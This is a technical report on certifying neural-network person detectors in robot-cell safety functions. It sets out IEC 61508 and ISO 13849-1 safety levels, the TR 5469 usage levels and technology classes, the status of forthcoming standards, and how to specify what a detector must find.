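# Certifying Neural-Network Perception in Machine Safety Functions

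## Machine safety functions, safety levels and learned detection

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with protective systems that must work when needed, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel rises too far, or a stop that halts a robot when a person walks up to it. Its basic unit is the safety function. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and software-based safety systems, defines this as a function that brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. The same definition appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on artificial intelligence in functional safety. A robot that can crush a person and can also fling a workpiece out of its gripper presents two hazardous events,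 and a device that stops the robot when someone approaches addresses only the first.

Safety functions come second in the order of protective measures. Designers first try to remove the hazard by changing the machine, for instance by making it slower or weaker. They then use guards and protective devices against the hazards that remain, and rely on warnings and instructions only for what those measures don't cover.

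A camera and a neural network can perform one part of such a function, detecting the person. A learned detector is a trained neural network that computes from sensor data whether a person is present. Unless stated otherwise, this report assumes that its weights (the numbers set by training) stay fixed once the machine is in use. Getting an independent assessor to accept such a component is hard, partly because of how the field measures safety.

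### The robot cell

For example, an industrial robot might unload pallets in a cell with one side open so that pallets can go in and out, and a camera covering the opening. When a person enters the monitored zone, the safety function stops the robot before the person can reach it. This automatic stop is called a protective stop.

Three parts carry out the function in series. The sensor part, made up of the camera and the detector, outputs a signal that means "person" or "no person". The logic part, a safety controller, reads that signal and withdraws the robot's permission to move if there is a person. The actuator part consists of the contactors, heavy switches that cut the power to the drives. According to *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer et al., 2025), the handbook on the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 from the German accident insurers' research institute,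 the chain starts where the safety-related signal arises and ends at the outputs of the power switching elements. The motors are not part of the chain if the machine is harmless without power. If the robot's arm would sag when the power is cut, the designer has to add something like a mechanical brake.

A description of a safety function is useful only if it specifies both what must happen and how likely that is to happen when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) calls these functionality and safety integrity in its overview of the IEC 61508 standard, which it publishes. Its example is a valve that must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and must do so with a stated level of reliability.

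The cell has one camera, which delivers 10 images per second. People enter twice an hour, and the cell runs 16 hours a day. An entry is one approach of one person into the monitored zone and makes one demand on the safety function. That gives 32 entries and 576,000 images a day, or 11,680 entries a year if the cell runs all year. Designers assume that people approach a machine at 1.6 metres per second, so a person covers 16 centimetres between two images. The sensor end can fail in two ways. In a missed detection, the detector fails to register in time a person who should trigger the stop. Missed detections are counted per entry, not per image, unless the text states otherwise. In a false stop, the robot halts although nobody is there.

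### Safety levels and what the numbers mean

Machine builders grade the reliability of a safety function on one of two scales. ISO 13849-1 uses performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e. IEC 61508 uses safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 62061, *Safety of machinery* (2021), which adapts IEC 61508 to machinery, also uses SIL but stops at 3, because the machinery standards assume that no machine poses a SIL 4 risk.

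Both scales are based on PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous when it leaves the function unable to act. ISO 13849-1 long used the symbol PFHD and defined it as a probability per hour, but its 2023 edition changed the definition to a frequency. IEC 61508 uses a different measure, the probability of failure on demand, for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. The cell has two entries an hour, far above that limit, so PFH applies.

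| PFH (per hour) | PL | SIL | Running time per dangerous failure, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 10,000 hours (about 1 year without a break) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

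The cell must reach SIL 2 or PL d, which means a PFH below 10⁻⁶. It runs 5,840 hours a year, so the limit corresponds to one dangerous failure in 171 years. At that limit, a manufacturer with a thousand such cells in the field would expect almost six dangerous failures a year.

The limit applies to the sum of the PFH values of sensor, logic and actuator. Hauke and colleagues give a rule of thumb for parts whose exact values are unknown: three PL d parts in series still make a PL d function, but four make only PL c. The rule assumes that each part's value is in the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, at about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. Three such parts total 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ and four total 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is over the limit. A learned detector therefore cannot use up the whole allowance, because the controller and the contactors also add to the total.

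The chain's safety level also cannot exceed that of its weakest part, even if the sum of the failure probabilities would allow a higher one, because some of the requirements for a level are not numerical.

### From risk to required level

To determine whether a safety function needs PL d rather than c or e, a designer assesses the risk of the machine without that function. ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for this, called the risk graph, based on three factors. Severity is S1 for injuries that normally heal and S2 for irreversible injury or death. Exposure is F1 if rare or short and F2 if frequent or long. The chance of getting out of the way is rated P1 or P2.

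An industrial robot can kill, so the cell gets S2. Exposure is rated F1 if people enter less than once every 15 minutes and spend no more than one twentieth of the operating time in the danger zone. People enter the cell twice an hour, so it gets F1 as long as they spend no more than 48 minutes a day in the danger zone, an average of 90 seconds per entry. For avoidance, Hauke and colleagues reproduce a checklist in which a single worst rating is enough for P2. A machine part moving faster than one metre per second gets that rating, as does a hazard that reaches the person in under a second. A fast robot therefore gets P2, and the combination of S2, F1 and P2 gives PL d.

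If entries rise to five an hour, or if a technician regularly stays for several minutes, exposure becomes F2 and the same tree gives PL e, with a PFH limit ten times lower. Five entries count the same whether one person or five people make them. The standard also lets a designer lower the required level by one when reliability data or the accident record of comparable machines show that the hazardous event is improbable, but the designer must document the reasons. The example cell does not use this reduction.

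IEC 62061 uses a scoring method to assign a SIL. According to a data sheet from Pilz, a maker of safety controllers, the designer adds up points for frequency of exposure, probability of the event and difficulty of avoidance, then reads the SIL from a table using this sum and the severity of harm. Many types of machine need neither method because a standard for that type already sets the level.

### Random and systematic failure

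Two kinds of failure can defeat a safety function, and the standards treat them quite differently.

A random hardware failure happens because a component degrades, as when a contactor welds shut or a transistor breaks down. Nobody can predict when a particular component will fail, but large numbers of identical components fail at a fairly steady rate, which manufacturers publish. An engineer calculates the PFH from these rates, the share of faults that built-in diagnostics find, and the structure (one channel or two). The calculation is an estimate, as Hauke and colleagues point out, and the simplified method in ISO 13849-1 tends to err on the safe side.

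A systematic failure has a cause that was present from the start, such as a case missing from the specification, a programming error or a part that cannot withstand the heat of the factory. TR 5469 adopts the IEC 61508 definition, under which such a failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing, the procedures or the documents. Replacing the faulty unit with a new one of the same type does not remove the cause. Duplicating the unit may not help either. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the English predecessor of the German handbook, describes two standard controllers that check each other but are both disabled by one overvoltage in their shared supply. This is a common cause failure, in which one cause defeats two or more channels at once.

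The standards set no rate for systematic failures. Instead, they require a functional safety plan with named responsibilities, a written specification that someone else checks, development in stages with a test for each stage, and control of every later change. They also require certain product features, above all that loss of power must lead to the safe state. These requirements are stricter at higher safety levels. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of university lecture slides on IEC 61508 by Lundteigen and Rausand, accordingly presents the PFH bands as measures for random hardware failures. A SIL covers random hardware failures by calculation and systematic failures through these requirements.

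Development practice matters at least as much as calculation. According to IEC's overview, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, but as systems grew more complex, they had to address systematic failures too, and these became the main reason for having SILs. The overview cites a study by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44 per cent of the incidents, design and implementation in 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent, so in almost two thirds of them the primary cause was present before the system went into service. The study is old and its sample is too small for exact percentages, but specification was the most common cause by a wide margin, and it is also the weak point of a learned detector.

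### How conventional devices detect a person

The devices that guard robot cells today detect a person by a physical effect. In a light curtain, a row of transmitters sends parallel infrared beams to a row of receivers, and the output switches off as soon as something interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sends out short infrared pulses by way of a rotating mirror, computes the position of a reflecting object from the pulse's return time and angle, and switches off its output if the object lies inside a programmed field. Each device has a stated detection capability, the size of the smallest object that it finds everywhere in its field. For scanners, Leuze's *Electro-sensitive protective devices*, a manufacturer's guide, gives settings from 30 to 150 millimetres. With the scanning plane 30 centimetres above the floor, the rules require 70 millimetres or finer, which is about the width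 of a leg. A technician can check the stated capability by moving a rod of that diameter through the field at several places and watching whether the output switches off and stays off.

The rod works as a test because these devices detect anything of a certain size or larger, and a person is always at least that size. Radar sensors apply the same principle to radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly a body reflects radar waves. Leuze gives 0.17 square metres as the minimum that the standards assign to a human being. Engineers thus measure a physical quantity instead of identifying a person, in a way that errs towards stopping the machine.

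These devices can also miss objects. A shiny surface near a light curtain can reflect light around an object, so that the receiver registers an unbroken beam. But the cause is known, and the remedy is a minimum distance to reflecting surfaces and a limit on the angle at which the optics send and receive light. The standards also cover faults inside the device. For PL d or SIL 2, a designer uses a Type 3 device, which must keep protecting people after any single safety-critical fault. *Safety of machinery* (IEC 62046, 2018), the application standard, has separate clauses for functional checks and for periodic inspection during the life of the machine.

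### Why anyone wants a learned detector

A light curtain responds to a pallet the same way it responds to a person, which is both a strength and a nuisance. In the example cell, pallets have to pass through the opening, so a light curtain across it would stop the robot for every pallet. The usual remedy is muting, which temporarily suspends the protective device while material passes. Muting needs extra sensors to confirm that the load is a pallet, and a person may still slip in between the load and the frame. Leuze recommends an additional vertical light beam beside the load for openings where this can happen. Other cells solve the problem with longer fences, or use more floor space to keep pallets and people apart.

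A detector that can tell a person from a pallet would make much of this unnecessary. The protection could stay active while the pallet moves, the robot would make fewer unnecessary stops, and the fence could be smaller. The commercial motive is that fewer false stops mean more output, but they could also improve safety. Hauke and colleagues report from experience that people tend to misuse or bypass protective equipment that gets in the way of their work.

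### Why a neural network fits neither category

Suppose a worker in grey overalls kneels beside a grey crate inside the monitored zone. The camera delivers a sharp image, the processor works correctly, and the code does what its programmer intended. But the network computes a score of 0.31 for "person", below the 0.5 threshold for a stop, so the robot keeps moving.

Under IEC 61508, this miss is a systematic failure, not a random hardware failure. Nothing has broken, and the same image run through the same weights will score 0.31 again. The miss follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, here a new training run, can remove it. The standards address systematic failure entirely through prescribed practices, but a trained network offers little to which those practices can be applied.

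In conventional software, a programmer turns a requirement into code, and a reviewer can compare the two and find the line that departs from the requirement. Nobody can specify what a person looks like in pixel values, so training adjusts a model's weights until its output fits a large collection of example images. TR 5469 describes the resulting behaviour as less "specification-driven" and more dependent on the data. A reviewer can check the matrix-multiplication library by the ordinary rules and find no errors, but this doesn't show whether the model will detect a kneeling worker. The technical report therefore puts such libraries and the trained model into different technology classes, and existing safety standards fully cover only the libraries' class. It also warns that a model is wrong where the training data lack important cases, and that further training on common situations can make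 it worse at rare ones that still occur. A kneeling person is a rare case, and very likely one in which stopping the machine matters.

*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, similarly concludes that a learned algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data, that its methods differ greatly from those the safety standards recommend, and that other safety arguments will have to compensate.

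A detector's miss rate is only partly comparable to the failure rate of a contactor. The misses look random from outside, because chance decides who walks in, in what clothes and under what light, and one could measure the share of people who go undetected over thousands of entries. But that share depends on the stream of entries as well as on the network. New overalls or a moved lamp may change it although nobody has touched the machine, and no one has a full list of the conditions that matter. A contactor's failure rate also depends on conditions, but they are few and the manufacturer lists them. The detector's 10 images a second are not independent attempts either, because grey overalls that contribute to a miss in one image are still there in the next.

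Ordinary software errors also show up only for certain inputs, and for decades the standards have not assigned them a rate. This was possible because the prescribed practice is supposed to leave practically no errors in a small safety program. A learned detector is known beforehand to have some remaining errors, and the developer can even count them on a test set. A detector that misses one person in a thousand would be good by the usual measures of computer vision, but in the example cell it would miss about twelve people a year.

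## Which standards apply and what they allow

Anyone who wants to use a learned detector in the robot cell's safety function must first determine whether the standards allow it. The machinery standards in force contain no requirements for neural networks, and their requirements for ordinary software rely on a written specification and readable code. The closest thing to a prohibition is a single line in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, and specialists disagree about how broadly it applies.

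### The line on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software. Its annexes grade development techniques for each SIL from 1 to 4 as highly recommended, recommended or not recommended, with a dash where there is no recommendation either way. According to Lundteigen's university course text, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, developers must explain why they skipped a highly recommended technique and should justify using one that is not recommended. The standard therefore strongly discourages techniques graded "not recommended" but does not ban them.

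Row 5 of Table A.2, which covers software architecture, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021), an overview of standards from the German research project ExamAI, reports that the row has no recommendation for or against at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that the grade is "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. The cell needs SIL 2, so this grade matters if the row applies to a person detector.

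As worded, the row on fault correction does not cover the detector in the cell. Fault correction means that software detects a fault in the system during operation and then repairs it or works around it. The neighbouring rows cover similar techniques, such as retrying a failed operation or continuing with reduced functions. Becker and colleagues point out that Part 7 of the standard describes AI as a very efficient way to predict and correct faults. The detector does not correct faults, since it only computes whether an image shows a person.

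Many specialists nevertheless read the row as applying to AI in general. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit the use of artificial intelligence". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) attributes the grade to dynamic reconfiguration, meaning that a learning system changes itself while in use. But Table A.2 has a separate row for dynamic reconfiguration, and a detector with fixed weights does not change itself.

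Table C.2 of the same part gives the strict reading better support. It relates each technique to properties that safety software should have. For AI, the properties in doubt include correctness with respect to the specification, freedom from design faults, understandability, predictable behaviour and a testable design. Lundteigen's explanations rest mainly on the lack of a specification and on code that cannot be reviewed, so they apply to a person detector as much as to fault-correcting software.

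Row 5 therefore matters little, because a developer who persuades an assessor that it is irrelevant still has to deal with all the other rows, including the one that recommends tracing each safety requirement into the software architecture. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), a critique of TR 5469, Ladkin observes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software whose inner workings resist analysis. He adds that statistical methods could in theory replace those techniques, but their use for safety software is controversial.

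### What the machinery standards add

A machine builder normally works with ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061 rather than IEC 61508. However, IEC 62061 does not cover the development of a learned detector. Its scope, in the Slovenian edition published by SIST (2021), excludes the design of complex programmable subsystems and assigns it to IEC 61508. Even a microcontroller board counts as complex, so the computer that runs a neural network does too. The builder can still use IEC 62061 to combine a finished detector with the safety controller and the contactors.

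ISO 13849-1 distinguishes embedded software, which a device manufacturer writes, from application software, which a machine builder writes for a safety controller. For embedded software, it requires IEC 61508-3 only at PL e. Up to PL d, it has its own list of measures, including a structured specification, coding rules, code review and functional tests. The cell needs PL d, so a developer could try to stay within ISO 13849-1. But coding rules and code reviews cover only the program, not the trained weights. A draft revision of Part 2 (ISO, 2026) adds guidance on well-tried components and on which faults a designer may exclude, but this hardly helps with a trained network.

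### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, on 8 January 2024. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements, so nobody can claim conformity with it. Its most useful contribution is a classification with two scales. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to the safety function, and the technology class describes how far existing safety standards can cover the technology.

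The usage levels, as defined in TR 5469, look like this for a robot cell:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system; can decide automatically | A network whose "person" signal stops the robot |
| A2 | Inside the safety system; makes no automatic decision on the function | A network that checks the camera image for dirt on the lens |
| B1 | Used only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A tool that generates the stop program for the safety controller |
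| B2 | Used only in development; no automatic decision | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network that slows the robot early, so that a scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect because of strict separation | A network that counts pallets on its own computer |

TR 5469 notes that the rating of a diagnostic function can change with its role. If nothing else would reveal a dirty lens, the safety of the cell depends on the lens check, and the check matters far more than it would as one diagnostic among many.

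Class I means a developer can build and review the technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II means these standards cover it only in part, but the developer can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III means the standards do not suffice and no such methods are known.

Within one detector, the arithmetic libraries are class I, while the deep learning model is more likely class II or III. A model learned from data can still be class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters afterwards, as they can with a simple linear function, and so treat it like other software. Neural networks usually have far too many parameters for this.

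The combination of the two scales gives the following result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing safety standards | Existing concepts of risk reduction plus additional requirements | No suitable methods known |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

At levels A1 to C, the network may learn only during development, so even a network outside the safety function has to keep its weights fixed in operation if it influences the function indirectly. Learning in operation is possible only at level D.

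The class II column of the table in TR 5469 has the same entry, "appropriate set of requirements", for every level from A1 to C. A footnote refers to the literature review in the later clauses for what these requirements might be. The table also does not distinguish between SIL 1 and SIL 3. A developer can learn from it that a class II detector at level A1 is conceivable, but still has to work out the requirements and how strict they should be for SIL 2.

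### Classifying the robot cell

The detector in the cell is at usage level A1 because its output triggers the protective stop automatically. The processor, the operating system and the inference libraries can be class I. The developer has to show that the trained model belongs in class II and not class III.

Some features of the cell support class II. The camera and the network's weights are fixed, the monitored zone is small, and the detector has to find only one kind of object. The operator can control the light and prescribe the clothing, and the developer can collect images from the actual place of use. These features make it plausible that known methods can show whether the detector is good enough, though they do not prove that it is. A detector of the same design for an arbitrary building site might well end up in class III, because the class depends on the state of knowledge and the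 application as well as the type of network.

A builder can avoid the question by moving the network out of the safety function. Suppose a conventional laser scanner triggers the protective stop, and the camera and network only slow the robot when someone walks towards the cell. The scanner then triggers fewer full stops. This is usage level C, and TR 5469 has almost the same example, an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot in time, provided the builder calculated the scanner's safety distance for the robot's full speed.

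Level C applies only if the builder does not rely on the network to reduce risk. Suppose people would enter five times an hour, but the network also switches on a warning light that turns most of them back, leaving two entries an hour. In the risk graph, five entries give PL e and two give PL d. A builder who uses the lower number to justify a PL d scanner relies on the network for part of the risk reduction. The network's failure is then critical to the level of acceptable risk, which the definition of level C rules out.

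A network that mutes a light curtain when it recognises a passing pallet belongs in A1, even though it may look like an accessory, because an error can switch off the protection just as a person walks in.

If the network only counts pallets on a separate computer with no connection to the robot's controls, it is at level D, and the builder has to demonstrate only the separation. In both variants, the scanner still reacts to every pallet in the opening, which is the problem the learned detector was meant to solve. Even so, the conventional route has the most backing in the standards. According to Becker and colleagues, where safety is at stake, an earlier technical report on trustworthy AI, ISO/IEC TR 24028, refers only to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

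### The three-stage realization principle

For class II, TR 5469 proposes a procedure for finding the missing requirements. It divides the creation of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise (training), and processing new inputs to generate outputs (inference). Ordinary safety software has no counterpart to the first stage, because data don't determine what a hand-written program does.

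At each stage, the developer defines desirable properties, then the topics that bear on each property, then detailed methods for those topics. The acceptance criteria follow from these methods, and the developer has to identify and confirm them during development.

In the robot cell, a desirable property might be that the data cover every posture in which people enter. Kneeling and crouching would then be one topic, counting the images of each posture a method, and a minimum count the criterion. For training, the developer might want reproducible results, and could test this by training several times with different random starting values and setting a limit on how much the miss rates may differ. For inference, the processor in the cell must compute the same scores as the development computer, within a set tolerance and time.

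An overall argument then has to show that all the criteria together make the risk acceptable under a principle that does not depend on the technology. TR 5469 lists several such principles, including ALARP (the risk is as low as reasonably practicable) and GAMAB (a French abbreviation for the rule that a new system must be at least as good overall as a comparable existing one). For the cell, GAMAB would suggest a comparison with the laser scanner. The argument can take the form of an assurance case, also called a safety case.

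The principle contains no numbers. It prompts developers to consider the data and training as well as the finished program, but two developers could follow it faithfully and arrive at quite different criteria. Annex B of the report contains worked examples, which the report describes as non-exhaustive.

Ladkin doubts that the report's description of AI systems is general enough, because it treats them as a kind of oracle that answers queries with predictions. This does not fit adaptive flight control, for instance, where a network's output changes the commands to the aircraft in a feedback loop. The objection matters little for the robot cell, where the detector does turn an input into a prediction and a conventional safety controller acts on it.

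### Which techniques still work for a network

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of techniques in IEC 61508-3 and comments on how each one applies to AI. It is meant for class I elements but is also useful for class II because it shows where the ordinary techniques stop working. It lists most techniques as also applicable to AI, and the exceptions mostly concern the trained model.

IEC 61508-3 has developers trace every system safety requirement to a software requirement. According to the annex, this is hard for "detect all pedestrians" because it is difficult to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a partial remedy, the annex mentions sensor standards such as IEC TS 62998-1, which break person detection down into measurable quantities, for example a certain number of pixels that return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of which software computes it.

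Structural test coverage measures the share of a program's statements and branches that the tests have executed. In a hand-written program, an unexecuted branch may contain an unchecked case. A neural network has practically no branches and performs the same multiplications on every image, so a single picture of the empty cell can execute all its statements. Full coverage would then be no evidence that the detector can recognize a kneeling worker. According to the annex, the measure applies to the libraries and to the code that describes the model, but the possible inputs can be difficult to cover adequately.

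Coding standards and static analysis work for the libraries but are hard to apply to the model. Lines of code are a poor measure of a network's size, so the annex suggests limiting module size by the number of nodes, connections or layers. Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI system but hardly for the whole.

IEC 61508-3 highly recommends certified tools, but developers usually train networks with uncertified off-the-shelf software. The annex separates training from use, so a developer can train the model in a framework such as TensorFlow and then convert it with a certified tool into the program that runs in the machine.

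Not all of the comments are convincing. The annex calls stateless software design, in which a program keeps no memory of earlier inputs, unsuitable for AI but gives no reason. The technique seems better suited than most to a detector with fixed weights that evaluates each image separately, because such a detector keeps no state.

The annex says only that the requirements on fault correction (the disputed row 5) and dynamic reconfiguration are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3. It does distinguish a robot that adjusts its own weights on the job, which is dynamic reconfiguration, from regular updates, which go through a managed process. The annex accepts independent monitors and probabilistic testing for networks, and a class II argument will rely heavily on both.

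### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has been revising all of IEC 61508, and the new edition brings the technology classes into the standard. The draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), went to the national committees on 21 February 2025 for a vote that ended on 16 May. Its cover carries the warning that it "should not be used for reference purposes".

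The drafts differed on AI. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British standards body's summary of the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software. It applies to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows the SIL concept to be used for hardware that runs software of any of the three classes. A processor could therefore have a SIL even if the network running on it could not.

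The wording for Part 3 is garbled. BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* has a scope item that applies the document to class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, with no verb or condition. Read literally, this extends the software requirements to class III, for which TR 5469 identifies no suitable methods, but a few words are probably missing. Only the version in Part 1 makes sense alongside TR 5469.

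IEC registered the final version of Part 2, on hardware, for approval on 29 May 2026. The final vote on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's project records from mid-November do not show the result. National committees can only accept or reject a text at this stage, so if they accepted it, its technical content is settled. The 61508 Association, a British industry group whose members work on the revision, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page.

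The exact wording of the final scope is not public, but the standard's foreword is. Its list of changes to Part 1 includes a clarification of the scope on "artificial intelligence", with "software technology class" in brackets (IEC, 2026), so the classes have survived from the draft. According to the same item, the related requirements are limited to the hazard and risk analysis, for which it cites clauses on human factors and security, and there are further references to external guidance. This suggests that the new edition has no detailed requirements of its own for trained models. It is unclear from the foreword whether the final text still makes TS 22440 a condition for class II, as the draft did, or only mentions it as guidance. For the robot cell, this could decide whether a developer has to comply with TS 22440 or may use other methods if they can justify them.

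Neither AI nor the row on fault correction appears in IEC's (2026) list of significant changes to Part 3. The list does include guidance on "data driven systems", but the 2010 edition uses that term for systems that engineers configure with application data, such as tables of settings, rather than for machine learning. Two other changes probably matter more for a learned detector. New requirements for development tools could extend to training software, and new requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before, would affect every retrained model.

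### Where TS 22440 stands

TS 22440 is supposed to supply the requirements that TR 5469 lacks. BSI argued in the original proposal, *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, that the project was needed because existing general safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. According to BSI, a joint group of ISO and IEC experts from the committees on AI and functional safety is writing TS 22440. It covers the same three uses as TR 5469, including AI inside a safety function.

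Part 1 of the project contains the requirements, which a developer would apply together with the relevant functional safety standards. Part 2 contains guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects on 6 May 2024, and they were still at that stage in records from January 2025. They have probably advanced since, because the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. After a committee draft, a technical specification still needs a vote on its final draft. DIN, the German standards institute, opened a project in February 2025 to adopt Part 1 as a German document.

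The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore come out before TS 22440. If it keeps the condition from the draft, it would apply to developers of class II detectors only together with TS 22440. Until TS 22440 is published, they would have to use a draft of it or wait.

### What an engineer can cite now

In early December 2026, a developer of the robot cell has the following documents to work with:

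| Document | Status | Use for the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508:2010 | In force | Requirements for hardware, libraries, process and documentation |
| ISO 13849-1:2023, IEC 62061:2021 | In force | Required level; combining detector, controller and contactors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Published, guidance only | Classification and structure of the argument for the model |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Published, for road vehicles | Source of methods for data and AI requirements |
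| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed, result not known | Preparation only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Preparation only |

The engineer can claim conformity with the standards in force for everything except the trained model. For the model, TR 5469 is the obvious reference, even though it contains no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts take IEC documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, whether or not they are binding. A manufacturer who ignored TR 5469 would therefore find that hard to explain after an accident.

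ISO/PAS 8800 is the most detailed document available for AI in safety functions, but it covers only road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Unlike TR 5469, it contains requirements for conformity (ISO, 2024, preview). *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it works with two other vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, and ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system has no fault but is not capable enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI system itself.

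Failing to detect the worker in grey overalls fits the category of functional insufficiency better than anything in IEC 61508, which treats the miss as a systematic failure, like a programming error. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 derives the requirements for an AI system from sources that include the safety requirements for the function, a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation. A developer can follow the same steps for a robot cell, but cannot claim conformity for a machine, and the vehicle standards use a different scale of safety levels.

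The IET guide is more general. It gives advice under ten headings, from hazard analysis and data to maintenance, and is meant to complement IEC 61508. It also explains that where no established standard exists, the British authorities allow a manufacturer to argue from first principles that the system is safe, but expect caution where the consequences could be severe. In the United States, ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications (B11 Technical Report)* (2020) is specific to machinery and aims partly to help safety engineers, who know the hazards, communicate with data scientists, who know the limits of the model.

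The railway industry is more cautious. A draft amendment to its software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, mainly covers AI used as a development aid, for example to sort requirements or rank test cases, and AI in software that is not safety-critical. Most of these uses would be level B2 in TR 5469, and the draft provides no support for justifying a level A1 detector.

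No document lists the measures for a trained model at SIL 2, so the developer has to justify each one individually. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), another result of the ExamAI project, recommends this approach. It argues that the usual procedure, in which a table sets the measures for each SIL, can hardly work for machine learning, and that an assurance case should show why the chosen measures are sufficient for the particular application. The project presented the idea at a workshop to experts from industry, the German accident insurers and the standards committees, which tested whether it was plausible but not whether an assessor would accept such a case. The developer of the cell would do well to agree with the assessor on the classification as A1 and class II, and on the list of additional methods, before collecting any training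 images. European law may also determine who that assessor has to be.

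## Specifying what must be detected, where and how fast

Before collecting images, the developer of the robot cell also has to write down what the detector must do. "Stop the robot when a person enters the monitored zone" is too vague to test a detector against, because it doesn't specify whether a pair of legs behind a pallet counts as a person, how far someone may walk before the signal changes, or what should happen when low sun shines into the lens.

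In the Swedish bachelor's thesis *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) designed a camera system that recognises authorised workers and unlocks the gate to a rotating machine, and derived testable requirements for it from a hazard analysis. They rated each hazard to obtain a required PL, listed the safety functions that reduce the risk, and specified each function's inputs, outputs, PL and test method. They then set requirements for the network, each with an acceptance criterion and a metric. For example, the network may admit at most 1 per cent of unauthorised people. At about ten uses a year, they expect no more than one wrong admission in ten years. In the robot cell, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean 117 missed people a year, so such a criterion makes sense only together with the number of demands.

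### Who and what counts as a person

The machinery standard ISO 13855 determines how far a protective device must be from the hazard. Its current edition, *Positioning of safeguards with respect to the approach of the human body* (2024), covers people aged 14 and older and does not consider running, jumping or falling. The cell can adopt the same age limit if the factory keeps children out.

Sensors in public places need a wider description of what they must detect. IEC 62998-1, a specification for safety sensors of any technology, mentions objects that belong to a person, such as wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. IEC's *Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* (2026), the draft of the specification's next edition, has an annex on children's body sizes.

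The specification should list the postures that the system must detect, including crawling. *3D detection zone* (2026), published by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, reports a field test in which 43 school pupils aged 14 or over tried to crawl under an invisible detection zone. With the lower edge 300 millimetres above the floor, 41 succeeded. Most still succeeded at 250 millimetres, but only one did at 200 millimetres. A camera that looks down on the cell has no lower edge, but a network trained on upright people can also miss someone crawling.

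If the camera cannot see a person at all, the builder can change the cell's layout by limiting the height of pallets or adding a camera. For partly hidden people, the developer needs a threshold, such as a third of the body outline, and a rule for measuring it. The specification should also explicitly mention people carrying loads, because a large box held in front of the chest may leave little more than the worker's legs visible.

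Clothing is easier to specify with physical quantities. Part 3 of the sensor series, IEC's *Safety-related sensors used for the protection of persons* (2023), gives ranges of diffuse reflectance (the share of light that a surface scatters back) for skin and clothes. A developer can use these ranges to replace "dark clothing" with a measured range and choose test garments from both ends. But reflectance alone is not enough for a network, since grey overalls are hard to see mainly against a grey background.

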